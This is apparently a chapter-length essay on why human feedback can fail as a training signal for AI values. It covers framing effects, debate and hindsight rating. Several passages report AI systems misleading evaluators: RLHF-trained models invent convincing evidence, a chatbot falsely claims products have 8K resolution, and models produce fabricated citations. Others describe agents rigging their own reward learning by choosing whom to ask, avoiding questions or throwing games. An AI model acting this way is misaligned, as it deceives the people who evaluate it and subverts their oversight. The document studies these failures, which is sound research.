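Another simulation used a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. When the agent carried out its moves perfectly, labels from a judge who assumed perfection led to an average return of 7.92, against 3.49 when the judge assumed that one move in ten would be random. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels that assumed perfection led to a lower return than labels from a judge who expected the random moves, −8.45 against −7.36, because they encouraged walking along the cliff edge. When 10% of the agent's moves were random, labels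 that assumed perfection worked best, even though that assumption was wrong.

Real judges make forecasts of this kind too. In a study of simulated driving, Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of the car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. When participants were extremely confident in their answers, those who had seen the crashes chose caution more often than those who had seen the car drive well. The effect was small, and neither group of 46 differed significantly from a third group that had seen no video beforehand. Still, the two groups rated the same clips differently because they expected different things of the car.

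Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing judges a representative sample of how the current policy behaves. This works less well for the states queried in the query-and-retrain loop, because the policy may hardly have visited them and will behave differently after retraining. For example, a judge who approves of an assistant planning forty hours of someone's week is also guessing how well it would plan that much time.

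### When means no longer lead to ends

It is reasonable to judge an action by what it will lead to, but a value model goes wrong when it records the expected consequences as if the action were good in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

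They use an example with three states to show how much harm the confusion can do. An agent normally waits in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can reach a means, where the reward is -1 per step, and then an end, where it gets a large reward M. It then returns to the common state. If M is 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

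Suppose the value model gives the means a reward of 5, because judges liked seeing the agent get there. A full round then scores (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means forever scores 5 per step. So the policy will stay there, and its true reward will be −1 per step, the lowest average possible. The judges were right that reaching the means was good news, but only because they expected the agent to carry on to the end.

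Standard reward learning can produce this confusion from honest answers. Marklund and colleagues prove that if judges compare single steps and consider what they expect to follow, the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state, up to a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and long-run value, which can be just as harmful in their example. They acknowledge that their exact definition of the mixture probably won't hold in real settings, so the example shows that the danger exists but not how common it is.

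Strong optimisation makes the danger worse because it breaks the link between a means and the end that made it worth having. Suppose people like having two hours planned because it leaves them more free time. A value model that assigns value to the planning itself will keep rewarding the assistant for planning even when no free time is left. This can happen even if people judge the familiar cases correctly.

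### Approval that rises without correctness

The best-known attempt to measure the problem with human judges is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained two language models, both small by current standards. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on people's comparisons of chatbot answers and a task-specific one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, to imitate the few simple tests that human evaluators tended to write.

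Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten minutes per program. Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but approval did:

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
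|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so the judges had not become careless. But incorrect programs now often passed all of their tests. These programs were also harder to read. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer.

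A later re-examination casts doubt on how much this tells us about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 482. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. Neither reward model was given the passage during training. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could improve little except how convincing the answers sounded.

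*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* repaired the set-up with the general reward model, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When the cuts to the reward model's input were put back, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of a rising score with falling accuracy did not return, so the cuts alone may not explain it. The paper did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, where the code had cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions. In an exchange published with the paper, Wen's team defended the cuts, saying that they are common in training software and that a reward model without the passage stands in for real judges who have no time to check a long document.

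The criticism is convincing for ordinary training, where the developer can supply the missing pages, so the effect sizes in the table are a poor guide to what happens when someone trains a chatbot properly. In a novel state there may be no missing pages to supply, and a reward that can't depend on the truth is then a realistic assumption. The human judges' results are a separate warning, because the judges did have the passage and three minutes with it was still not enough.

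Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in deployed products trained on user feedback. In a shopping task in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80% after RLHF, while empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and true statements chosen to mislead also became more frequent. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points to invented references as an especially clear case. Raters can tell an invented reference from a real one only by checking it, and developers leave out that expensive step when they collect preferences.

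### Letting judges see how things turn out

If judges are bad at forecasting, developers could wait to collect ratings until the outcome is known. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compare ratings given straight after a conversation with ratings given once the judge has seen its consequences. Waiting for real consequences is slow and sometimes harmful, so the researchers simulate them.

In the main test, a chatbot advises a customer choosing between three products, using a table of features that the customer can't see. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scores 0.8. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their true score fell below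 zero. One chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, although none did. A chatbot trained on ratings given in hindsight said that none had it.

The method separates the outcome the judge sees from the expectations the chatbot created. The simulator may be wrong about a television, but exaggerating the television's qualities doesn't change what the simulator shows, so the chatbot gains nothing by it. During training, a language model played both the customer and the judge. Liang and colleagues then ran an online study with real participants, who also made better choices with the chatbots trained this way and were more satisfied with them.

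Hindsight would also help with Alice's vegetables, because a judge who has seen the outcome has less need to reward the means to it. Its weak point in a novel state is the simulator. Persuasion doesn't work on the simulator, but a chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. A simulator whose data covers only people with up to two planned hours a week has no better basis than r1 for showing a judge what forty hours would be like. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, but a judge who has watched a simulated year of planned weeks must still decide whether it was a good year.

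### Letting systems argue in front of the judge

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't find a mistake alone can recognise it once an opponent points it out. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, where one system argues for a single answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it. Consultancy is closer to ordinary human feedback, in which the judge hears one side.

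*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) reports 507 decisions by human judges on little-known scientific and technical developments. One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. About half the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Each read a debate with three short turns per side, and the same language model played both debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

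These are real gains, but the judges were choosing between two answers, so guessing would give 50%, and they ended up not far above that. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question improved answers to a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so there is little reason to think that the correction carries over. Combining several judges' answers by weighted voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was less reliable. On panels of similar judges, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. On more varied panels, the pattern reversed.

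An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar result on a subject where people held strong opinions. Human judges of claims about COVID-19 became 6.9% more accurate after a debate and 1.3% less accurate after consultancy. Language models that imitated particular kinds of people did better with debate than the people themselves, reaching 78.5% accuracy compared with 70.1%. However, replacing human judges with models may not be an easy improvement, because Carro and colleagues found that debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

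Debate depends on the debaters having knowledge or skill that the judge lacks. In the earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Without such an advantage, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and one study found that it helped only if the debaters were better at the task than the judge. If neither debater has any data on a novel state, the judge may see only two extrapolations.

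A simpler form of help is *critique*, where an AI system lists possible flaws in an output and the judge checks them. It suits a long program because confirming a flaw may be much faster than finding it. But Wen and colleagues pointed out that most studies of critique and similar aids had not tested them on subtle errors that mislead people. They named a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues as an exception.

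### Who scores the help?

Developers also have to train the helper, so they need to measure whether it helped. Carro and colleagues could count correct decisions because they had written the questions and knew the answers. Developers don't know the answers for a novel state. If they instead reward a critic for pointing out flaws that judges find useful, they are again training on approval, and they are relying on the same judges who needed help with the original output to decide whether the help was sound. The critic may then learn to raise objections that merely sound good.

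Debate partly answers this objection, because nobody has to rate helpfulness separately. Each debater tries to win, and exposing the other's mistakes is a good way to do it. But the judge still decides who won. In recent work that Carro and colleagues describe, a theoretical analysis found that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. In an experiment that trained debaters with a weaker language model as judge, accuracy on mathematics problems improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Another experiment found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback. Assistance can therefore still be useful, but its reliability has to be checked independently.

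*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the safety argument for debate assumes that the judge's verdicts are a trustworthy reward, that training finds good strategies, and that debaters do not win with *obfuscated arguments*, which are so tangled that nobody can find the flaw. A developer can test judges and helpers on questions with known answers and then rely on them where the answers are unknown, but this assumes that their skill carries over. That assumption is safer for predictions that can soon be checked against events. If a helper forecasts whether a government will ban the teddy bears, the outcome will eventually show whether the forecast was right, whatever the judges thought of the helper's reasoning.

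Some disagreements would remain even if the judges had perfect help. Two members of the teddy-bear panel could learn all they wanted to know about the tissue, the shareholders and the likely public reaction, agree on all of it, and still disagree about whether to approve the plan. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions of this general kind. Neither the judges nor the debaters had a correct answer to consult, so accuracy could not be calculated. If an argument changed a panel member's vote, the developers would have no basis for counting the change as a correction.

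## Wording the question: framing, order and response format

Even if everyone on the teddy-bear panel has the facts right, the verdict may depend on how the developers ask for it. A *framing effect* is a change in judgment that comes from how someone describes, orders or asks about the same facts. Psychologists first measured these effects with gambles and disaster plans, then with moral dilemmas. Researchers have begun to measure them in the comparisons that train AI systems.

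### Same facts, different answers

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and taking a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The options are the same in both versions. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports that 72% preferred the certain option in the first version and only 22% in the second.

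A value model trained on the first group's answers would learn that people dislike gambling with lives, while one trained on the second group's would learn that they prefer it. More answers to the same wording would only strengthen whichever lesson it had learned.

How people are asked to respond can matter as much as how their options are described. In an invented example, one gamble has a 90% chance of winning $10 and another has a 10% chance of winning $90, so each pays $9 on average. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that, with pairs of this kind, many people choose the gamble with the better odds but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. This pattern is called a *preference reversal*. The usual explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win, while people who choose pay more attention to the odds. A reward model has to give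 each option one score, so it can't fit both answers, because the first gamble would have to score both above and below the second.

Moral judgments can reverse in the same way. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 people. When people judged the cases separately, they rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one person indirectly to save a few. When they judged the two cases together, they reversed this ranking, perhaps because the numbers saved are easier to compare side by side. Developers who ask judges to rate one output at a time could therefore get the opposite ranking to developers who ask judges to compare outputs, even if all the judges answer honestly.

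Even the choice of moral term affects people's judgments. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave people 15 short cases and varied the adjective in the question. People were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". *It's not right but it's permitted* notes that researchers often treat such terms as synonyms, although the evidence that people do so is mixed. A panel might well agree that making the bears is wrong but decline to forbid it.

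### Philosophers as judges

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether expert judges are less affected by framing and order. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The study used versions of the trolley problem in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker into its path, and in Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. The study also used the disease problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident.

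| What the researchers counted | One form | Other form |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers choosing the gamble | People "will die": 79% | People "will be saved": 32% |
| Other academics choosing the gamble | People "will die": 83% | People "will be saved": 43% |
| Everyone rating Push and Switch equally bad | Switch first: 24% | Push first: 45% |
| Everyone rating Drop and Switch equally bad | Switch first: 46% | Drop first: 70% |

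The trolley figures come mostly from changes in how people rated Switch. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), its average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. People who had just condemned pushing the hiker seem to have judged Switch more harshly to be consistent, but people who had just accepted Switch became only slightly more tolerant of pushing. Anyone inferring a judge's principles from the two ratings would reach different conclusions depending on which case came first.

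Thinking for longer did not reduce the framing and order effects. The researchers told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and these participants spent about twice as long on the questions. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who called themselves experts on these problems, or who said they already had a stable opinion about them. The expert groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, and the result for a 15-second wait may not apply to a panel that deliberates for a week. Still, it would be unwise to assume that educated judges who think carefully are immune.

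Judges' general principles may be somewhat steadier than their verdicts on cases, but they still depend on the examples that come before them. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the cases also changed which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. The 2015 study did not reproduce this for the best-known principle, that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. It did find that philosophers who had read Drop were more likely than those who had read Push to say that harming someone in a personal way is better than doing so impersonally (32% against 22%).

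One defence of the judges is that the two wordings of the disease problem are not equivalent. People may read "200 people will be saved" as at least 200, and "400 people will die" as at least 400. It then makes sense to accept the certain option in the first version and gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, people should respond to a wording in the same way whether it comes first or second. In fact, when a wording came second, answers to it moved towards those that other people gave to the opposite wording. This is good evidence that the ambiguity is not the full explanation, but developers can easily remove it by stating that exactly 200 people will live and exactly 400 will die.

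### How many judgments survive a change of wording?

McDonald and colleagues combined 109 published articles, with 49,564 participants, on moral judgments about options described by either their good or their bad outcomes. When separate groups saw the two descriptions, the average difference in judgment was 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and adjusting for this reduced the difference to 0.22. If opinions follow a bell curve and half of people approve of a plan under one description, a shift of 0.50 would raise approval to about 69% under the other, and a shift of 0.22 would raise it to about 59%.

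Either shift could reverse a close vote. However, the evidence is narrower than the number of participants suggests, because about 85% of the measured effects come from the disease problem or variants of it. Effects also varied a lot between studies, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect for any new question.

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of McDonald's co-authors, had earlier argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that the effects exist but leave most judgments unchanged. In one study she discusses, participants read about a man who lies to sell a defective car. Lying to a friend seemed worse than lying to a stranger to 88% of those who read about the stranger first, and to 66% of those who read about the friend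 first. She concludes that the order determined 22% of judgments and made no difference to the other 78%. Averaging over the studies that found a significant effect, she estimates that about 80% of judgments would stay the same. She leaves out the original disease problem, where the gap was 50 points, because participants said what they would choose, not what is morally right.

Her calculation assumes that a change of wording pushes everyone in the same direction. If 60% of one group approve of a plan and 40% of another group approve under a different wording, at least 20% of people would answer differently if the wording changed. But the figures would be the same if everybody changed their answer, with 60% going from yes to no and 40% from no to yes. Nobody suggests that this extreme case is common, but it shows that 80% is only the maximum share of people whose answers would stay the same.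 McDonald and colleagues make a related criticism, that comparing groups hides differences between people and between kinds of judgment.

Researchers have to ask the same people more than once to find out how many change their judgments when the framing changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the case against some moral judgments had become stronger. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that reframing can make a judgment stronger or weaker without reversing it. This matters for a reward model, which learns both which of two outputs is better and by how much.

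Demaree-Cotton gives two reasons to expect everyday moral judgments to be steadier than her 80% figure suggests. Other research suggests that framing effects weaken or disappear when people have strong opinions or a personal stake, and most of the moral studies used strange dilemmas in which the right answer is hard to see. Both reasons are plausible, but they also suggest that judgments will be less steady in the query-and-retrain loop than in everyday life, because the loop selects strange dilemmas.

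Real questions can also combine several framing choices. If three of them acted independently and each left 80% of judgments unchanged, only about 51% would be unchanged by all three. Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on how such effects combine.

Developers can probably worry less about the judge's surroundings. Research on priming once suggested that holding a hot coffee or sitting at a dirty desk could change people's moral judgments. The Experimental Philosophy Blog argues that framing effects now need an explanation that doesn't assume priming effects are real.

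### Which question did the judge answer?

Framing can also change which of several reasonable questions a judge answers. Losing money on a lottery is a worse outcome than winning, but buying the ticket may have been an equally bad decision either way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this difference between outcomes and decisions in a small driving game. Players lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. The researchers taught all participants these values and then asked them to compare short clips of driving.

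People could judge a clip by the points it earned, which the paper calls *partial return*, or by how far its moves fell short of the best available ones, which it calls *regret*. A learning algorithm has to assume some such rule in order to work backwards from the answers to the values. The researchers tried to make people's answers fit one rule or the other:

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Effect on answers |
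|---|---|---|
| Displayed the points or the regret for each clip | 39 to 43 | Clear shift towards the displayed quantity |
| Trained people to calculate one of them | 10 | Clear shift towards the trained rule |
| Trained people in one game, then tested them in another | 10 | Clear shift for points, none for regret |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Small shifts, significant only for points |

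In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards the points rule. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get them to consider where the vehicle ended up. The only significant shift, however, was towards judging the quality of the decisions.

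The wording results come from so few people that they are weak evidence about any particular phrase. The display and training results are stronger, and developers can use them to try to get judges to answer the question that the algorithm assumes. If this works, the answers will be easier to interpret, but the developers may still have chosen the wrong question. A judge who prefers the forty-hour planned week might mean that the week went well or that handing over the planning was a wise decision. In the game, the researchers knew what every outcome was worth because they had set the points, but nobody has done this for the forty-hour week.

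### Swapped choices and reversed labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether judges would notice if someone reversed their choice. In *choice blindness* experiments, researchers secretly replace what a person chose and ask the person to explain the choice. Wu had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for an explanation showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected.

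People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant had chosen an answer that referred to the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant was then shown a different answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% overstates how often people were fooled. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation fitted the person's original choice, which suggests some memory of it. In another 35.5%, the explanation was too vague to match either answer, and in only 21% did it clearly defend the replacement. The page also showed just one answer, so people had nothing to compare it to. Most importantly, the swap came after the choice, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of ordinary preference labels are wrong. Developers still can't rely on judges to catch a mistake in the record, or treat a fluent explanation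 as proof of a firm preference.

In the second experiment, Wu tested fifteen language models as judges, all since overtaken by newer models. When a calm follow-up message attributed the wrong choice to the model, nine of the fifteen accepted it at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation made four models significantly more likely to accept the false attribution, in the worst case raising acceptance from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure was much more effective, with a median acceptance rate of 91.4% across thirteen models when the message correctly stated the model's choice but urged it to reconsider. Using these models instead of human judges would therefore have replaced one weakness with another.

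The third experiment reversed some of the labels used to train two small reward models. Reversing 10% at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a loss that routine checks could easily miss. Randomly reversing about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. With half the labels reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of many candidate answers was no better than choosing at random, yet the score the reward model gave the chosen answer kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

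It also mattered which labels Wu reversed. Reversing 30% of labels at random changed the smaller model's preference on about 20% of test pairs, while reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed it on 40%. Random errors leave more right labels than wrong ones among every kind of comparison, so a model can average them out. It can't do this when the labels on all the close pairs are reversed, because no right labels remain among them. That cannot be the whole explanation, because reversing the clearest 30% of pairs changed only 23% of preferences. Wu also attributes the difference to reward models learning disproportionately from close pairs.

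If framing mostly changes answers to close questions, its errors would resemble the more harmful kind. Wu found that language models accepted a false attribution more often when their preference had been weak, but did not show this for people. It is still a reasonable guess that human framing errors follow the same pattern, because people with strong opinions have been found to be harder to sway.

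### Asking in several forms

No known study has tested people's judgments of states that very strong optimisation has produced. The evidence comes from runaway trolleys, imaginary epidemics, a driving game and ordinary chatbot answers. Developers therefore can't look up how much the wording will matter for a question about semi-sentient bears, but they can measure it:

1. Write the question in several forms that give the same facts, including one that leads with the benefits and one that leads with the harms. Ask people who did not write them to look for differences in meaning.
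2. Vary the order of the cases and of the options. Ask some judges to compare plans and others to rate each plan separately, and try more than one moral term.
3. Assign the forms at random, so that each form comes first for some judges. Their first answers give the cleanest comparison between forms.
4. Ask some of the same judges again in another form, to see how many individuals change their answer. An earlier form can affect a later answer, so analyse these replies separately.
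5. Report the result for every form, along with the range between the highest and lowest.
6. If the majority changes from one form to another, record that as the result.

Suppose that 61% of judges approve of the bears when the question begins with what the shareholders gain, and 38% when it begins with the public's disgust. Pooling two equal groups gives about 50%, which looks like an evenly divided panel. The separate figures tell the developers something more useful, that the majority depends on what the question mentions first. (Whether each judge would give the same answer to the same form next week is a different matter, and needs a different test.)

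The procedure would need about 500 judges per form to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 59% approval, the size that the adjusted average implies. Detecting an effect as large as Tversky and Kahneman's would take fewer than 20. Developers could start with small groups to find large reversals and save larger samples for questions whose answers would change what the system does.

Judges may reverse their verdict because two descriptions give them different information. "Companions containing cultured human cells" leaves out the possibility that the bears are conscious, while "half-conscious creatures made from human brains" asserts that they partly are. If these descriptions produce different verdicts, the developers should rewrite both to include what is known and what isn't.

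McDonald and colleagues point out that when two forms really are equivalent but produce incompatible judgments, at least one judgment must be mistaken. The procedure cannot show which. Averaging does not solve this, because the average depends on which forms the developers happened to include. In the disease problem, averaging one version about lives saved and one about deaths gives 47% support for the certain option, but adding a second version about deaths, with the same result as the first, would lower it to 39%. Even when the forms agree, the answer may be wrong, because every form may leave out the same important fact.

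Developers could show judges both forms of the question together and ask for a final answer, which might help some people notice the conflict and resolve it. But showing both forms together is another way of asking the question. Moral judgments can reverse when people consider cases together rather than separately, and these reversals give no general reason to prefer the joint judgment.

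## Keeping the system from steering the answer

Two fair wordings of the same question can produce opposite majorities. Developers may not care which majority they get, but the AI system might have an incentive to favour one. For example, suppose the planning assistant will be scored by r1 if the judges approve of forty planned hours and by r2 if they don't. Its highest possible score is 40 under r1, by planning forty hours, and 5 under r2, by planning ten. With a wording that has a 60% chance of winning approval, its expected score is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 5 = 26. With a wording that has a 40% chance, it is 19. The 7-point gain comes entirely from the choice of wording and reflects no new information about what people want.

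How much this matters depends on how developers arrange the training. If they collect all the judgments and freeze the reward model before training the policy, the policy cannot change the judgments. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies the opposite arrangement, in which an agent learns its reward while pursuing it. The agent's actions can then affect the judge's answers, and changing those answers is one way to raise the score. The query-and-retrain loop lies between these arrangements. Each round may use a fixed reward model, but a system that plans beyond the current round, or is trained across several rounds, can gain from influencing the next set of answers.

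### Choosing a career by choosing whom to ask

Armstrong and his co-authors use the example of a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, and that parent's answer settles the matter. Banking is the easier goal to achieve, so the child gets 10 points if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". What the child can gain by choosing whom to ask depends on what the child already believes about the parents:

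| What the child believes | Expected points from asking the mother | Expected points from asking the father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

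In the last row, the child picks the career by picking the parent, so the conversation is a formality.

To define these terms exactly, let h be a complete history of what the agent did and observed, and P(h | π) the probability of that history under policy π. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by how likely the learning process makes each of them after h. A process is *unriggable* if

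Σ P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point. Otherwise it is *riggable*. When the child knows that the parents disagree, the sum is the banker's reward if the child asks the mother and the doctor's reward if the child asks the father. Under the other two beliefs, it is half of each, whichever parent the child asks.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent cannot control. The agent's history then matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

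P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. This holds if the parents agree, because there is already a right answer and either parent can report it.

If the parents answer independently, the child's choice of whom to ask can determine the career. In a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain about banking, and a child who asks the father becomes just as certain about medicine. The family is the same in both cases, so facts about it can't explain the difference. The process is still unriggable because the child can't predict the answers and so can't shift the average result in either direction.

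Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected rewards and the same best behaviour. But the counterpart may need odd reward functions. In the example of the independent parents, it has to use one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's for a family where both parents say "banker". So a system using an unriggable process may behave as if it were learning about the world and still pursue something nobody intended.

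An agent can manipulate a learning process even when it can't change the odds of each goal, as in this example from chess. A coin toss decides which side an agent plays, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal without changing the side, so that it scores when its opponent wins. A win for White has a 50% chance of becoming the goal whether or not the agent does this, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is far easier than winning, so the agent reverses the goal and throws the game. A developer who checked only whether the system had shifted the average verdict would find nothing wrong.

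A riggable process can also make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. A child who knows what each parent will say still asks her, because that scores 9 and asking the father scores only 1. Yet asking the father would have scored 1 point more under either the banker's reward or the doctor's. With an unriggable process, an agent following the best policy never accepts this kind of loss.

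Armstrong and colleagues then trained simple agents on a small grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lay one step from the start, and so did a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The father was also one step away and the mother two. Each step cost 0.1 points, and the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct:

| What the agent knew | What it did | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the mother's answer |
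|---|---|---|---|
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Visited the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both would say "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| The answers were independent | Asked the father, who was nearer, and obeyed him | 5.2 | 2.45 |

In the first case, the agent could have gone straight to the money for 9.9, but only an actual answer could determine its reward, so it went to get an answer it already knew.

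The agent that asked nobody is the most worrying for the loop. While it didn't ask, its reward stayed an even mix of the banker's and the doctor's, so the money was worth 5 points. Asking would have left it with a goal worth 1. A system that chooses its own questions might likewise avoid those whose answers would lower its score, so developers can't treat a lack of questions as a sign that nothing is in doubt.

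### Putting the reward out of reach

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what people would have said if the agent had not intervened. For example, an agent told to maximise a reward that someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If the instruction refers to a note from an hour ago, the agent can't change it. It also can't change what someone would have written an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still forge a note, but the forgery provides no information about what the person would have written.

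In the formal version, developers fix a default policy π₀ and define the reward in each environment by what the agent would have learned by following it:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h).

On the grid, the default policy was to walk to the mother. An agent trained this way went straight to the money when it knew she would say "banker" and took the stethoscope when it knew she would say "doctor". When it didn't know, it walked the extra distance to ask her and scored 5.0 on average, while the ordinary agent's true average was 2.45.

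The remedy requires developers to settle a great deal in advance because, according to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Even "ask a parent" needs a definition of "ask" and of "parent". This is a serious drawback for the query-and-retrain loop, whose main advantage is that developers can change the value model when something unexpected turns up.

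Novel states make the default harder to define. If nobody had switched on Armstrong's AI chief executive, nobody would have thought of the semi-sentient teddy bears, so no panel would have had a view on them. The developers would need a more elaborate default, such as the verdict of people who had never dealt with the system and who heard about the bears from an independent interviewer. They could approximate this by convening such a panel and drawing the wording at random from a list fixed beforehand, so that the system could not influence which wording was used. But the system would still have chosen the plan, and might have chosen one it predicted this panel would like.

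### When asking for advice stops working

In his work on reward splintering, Armstrong expects human advice to become less useful in two stages as a system gets better at predicting people. Advice starts to fail when the system can choose between two questions whose answers it can predict and which would lead to very different rewards. The system is then close to choosing its own reward and getting people to approve it. Armstrong suggests giving the system questions and answers that people have labelled as manipulative or not, and having it prefer questions that resemble those labelled non-manipulative. The system could also propose sample questions for people to label, as long as it didn't manipulate them while doing so, a condition Armstrong admits is circular.

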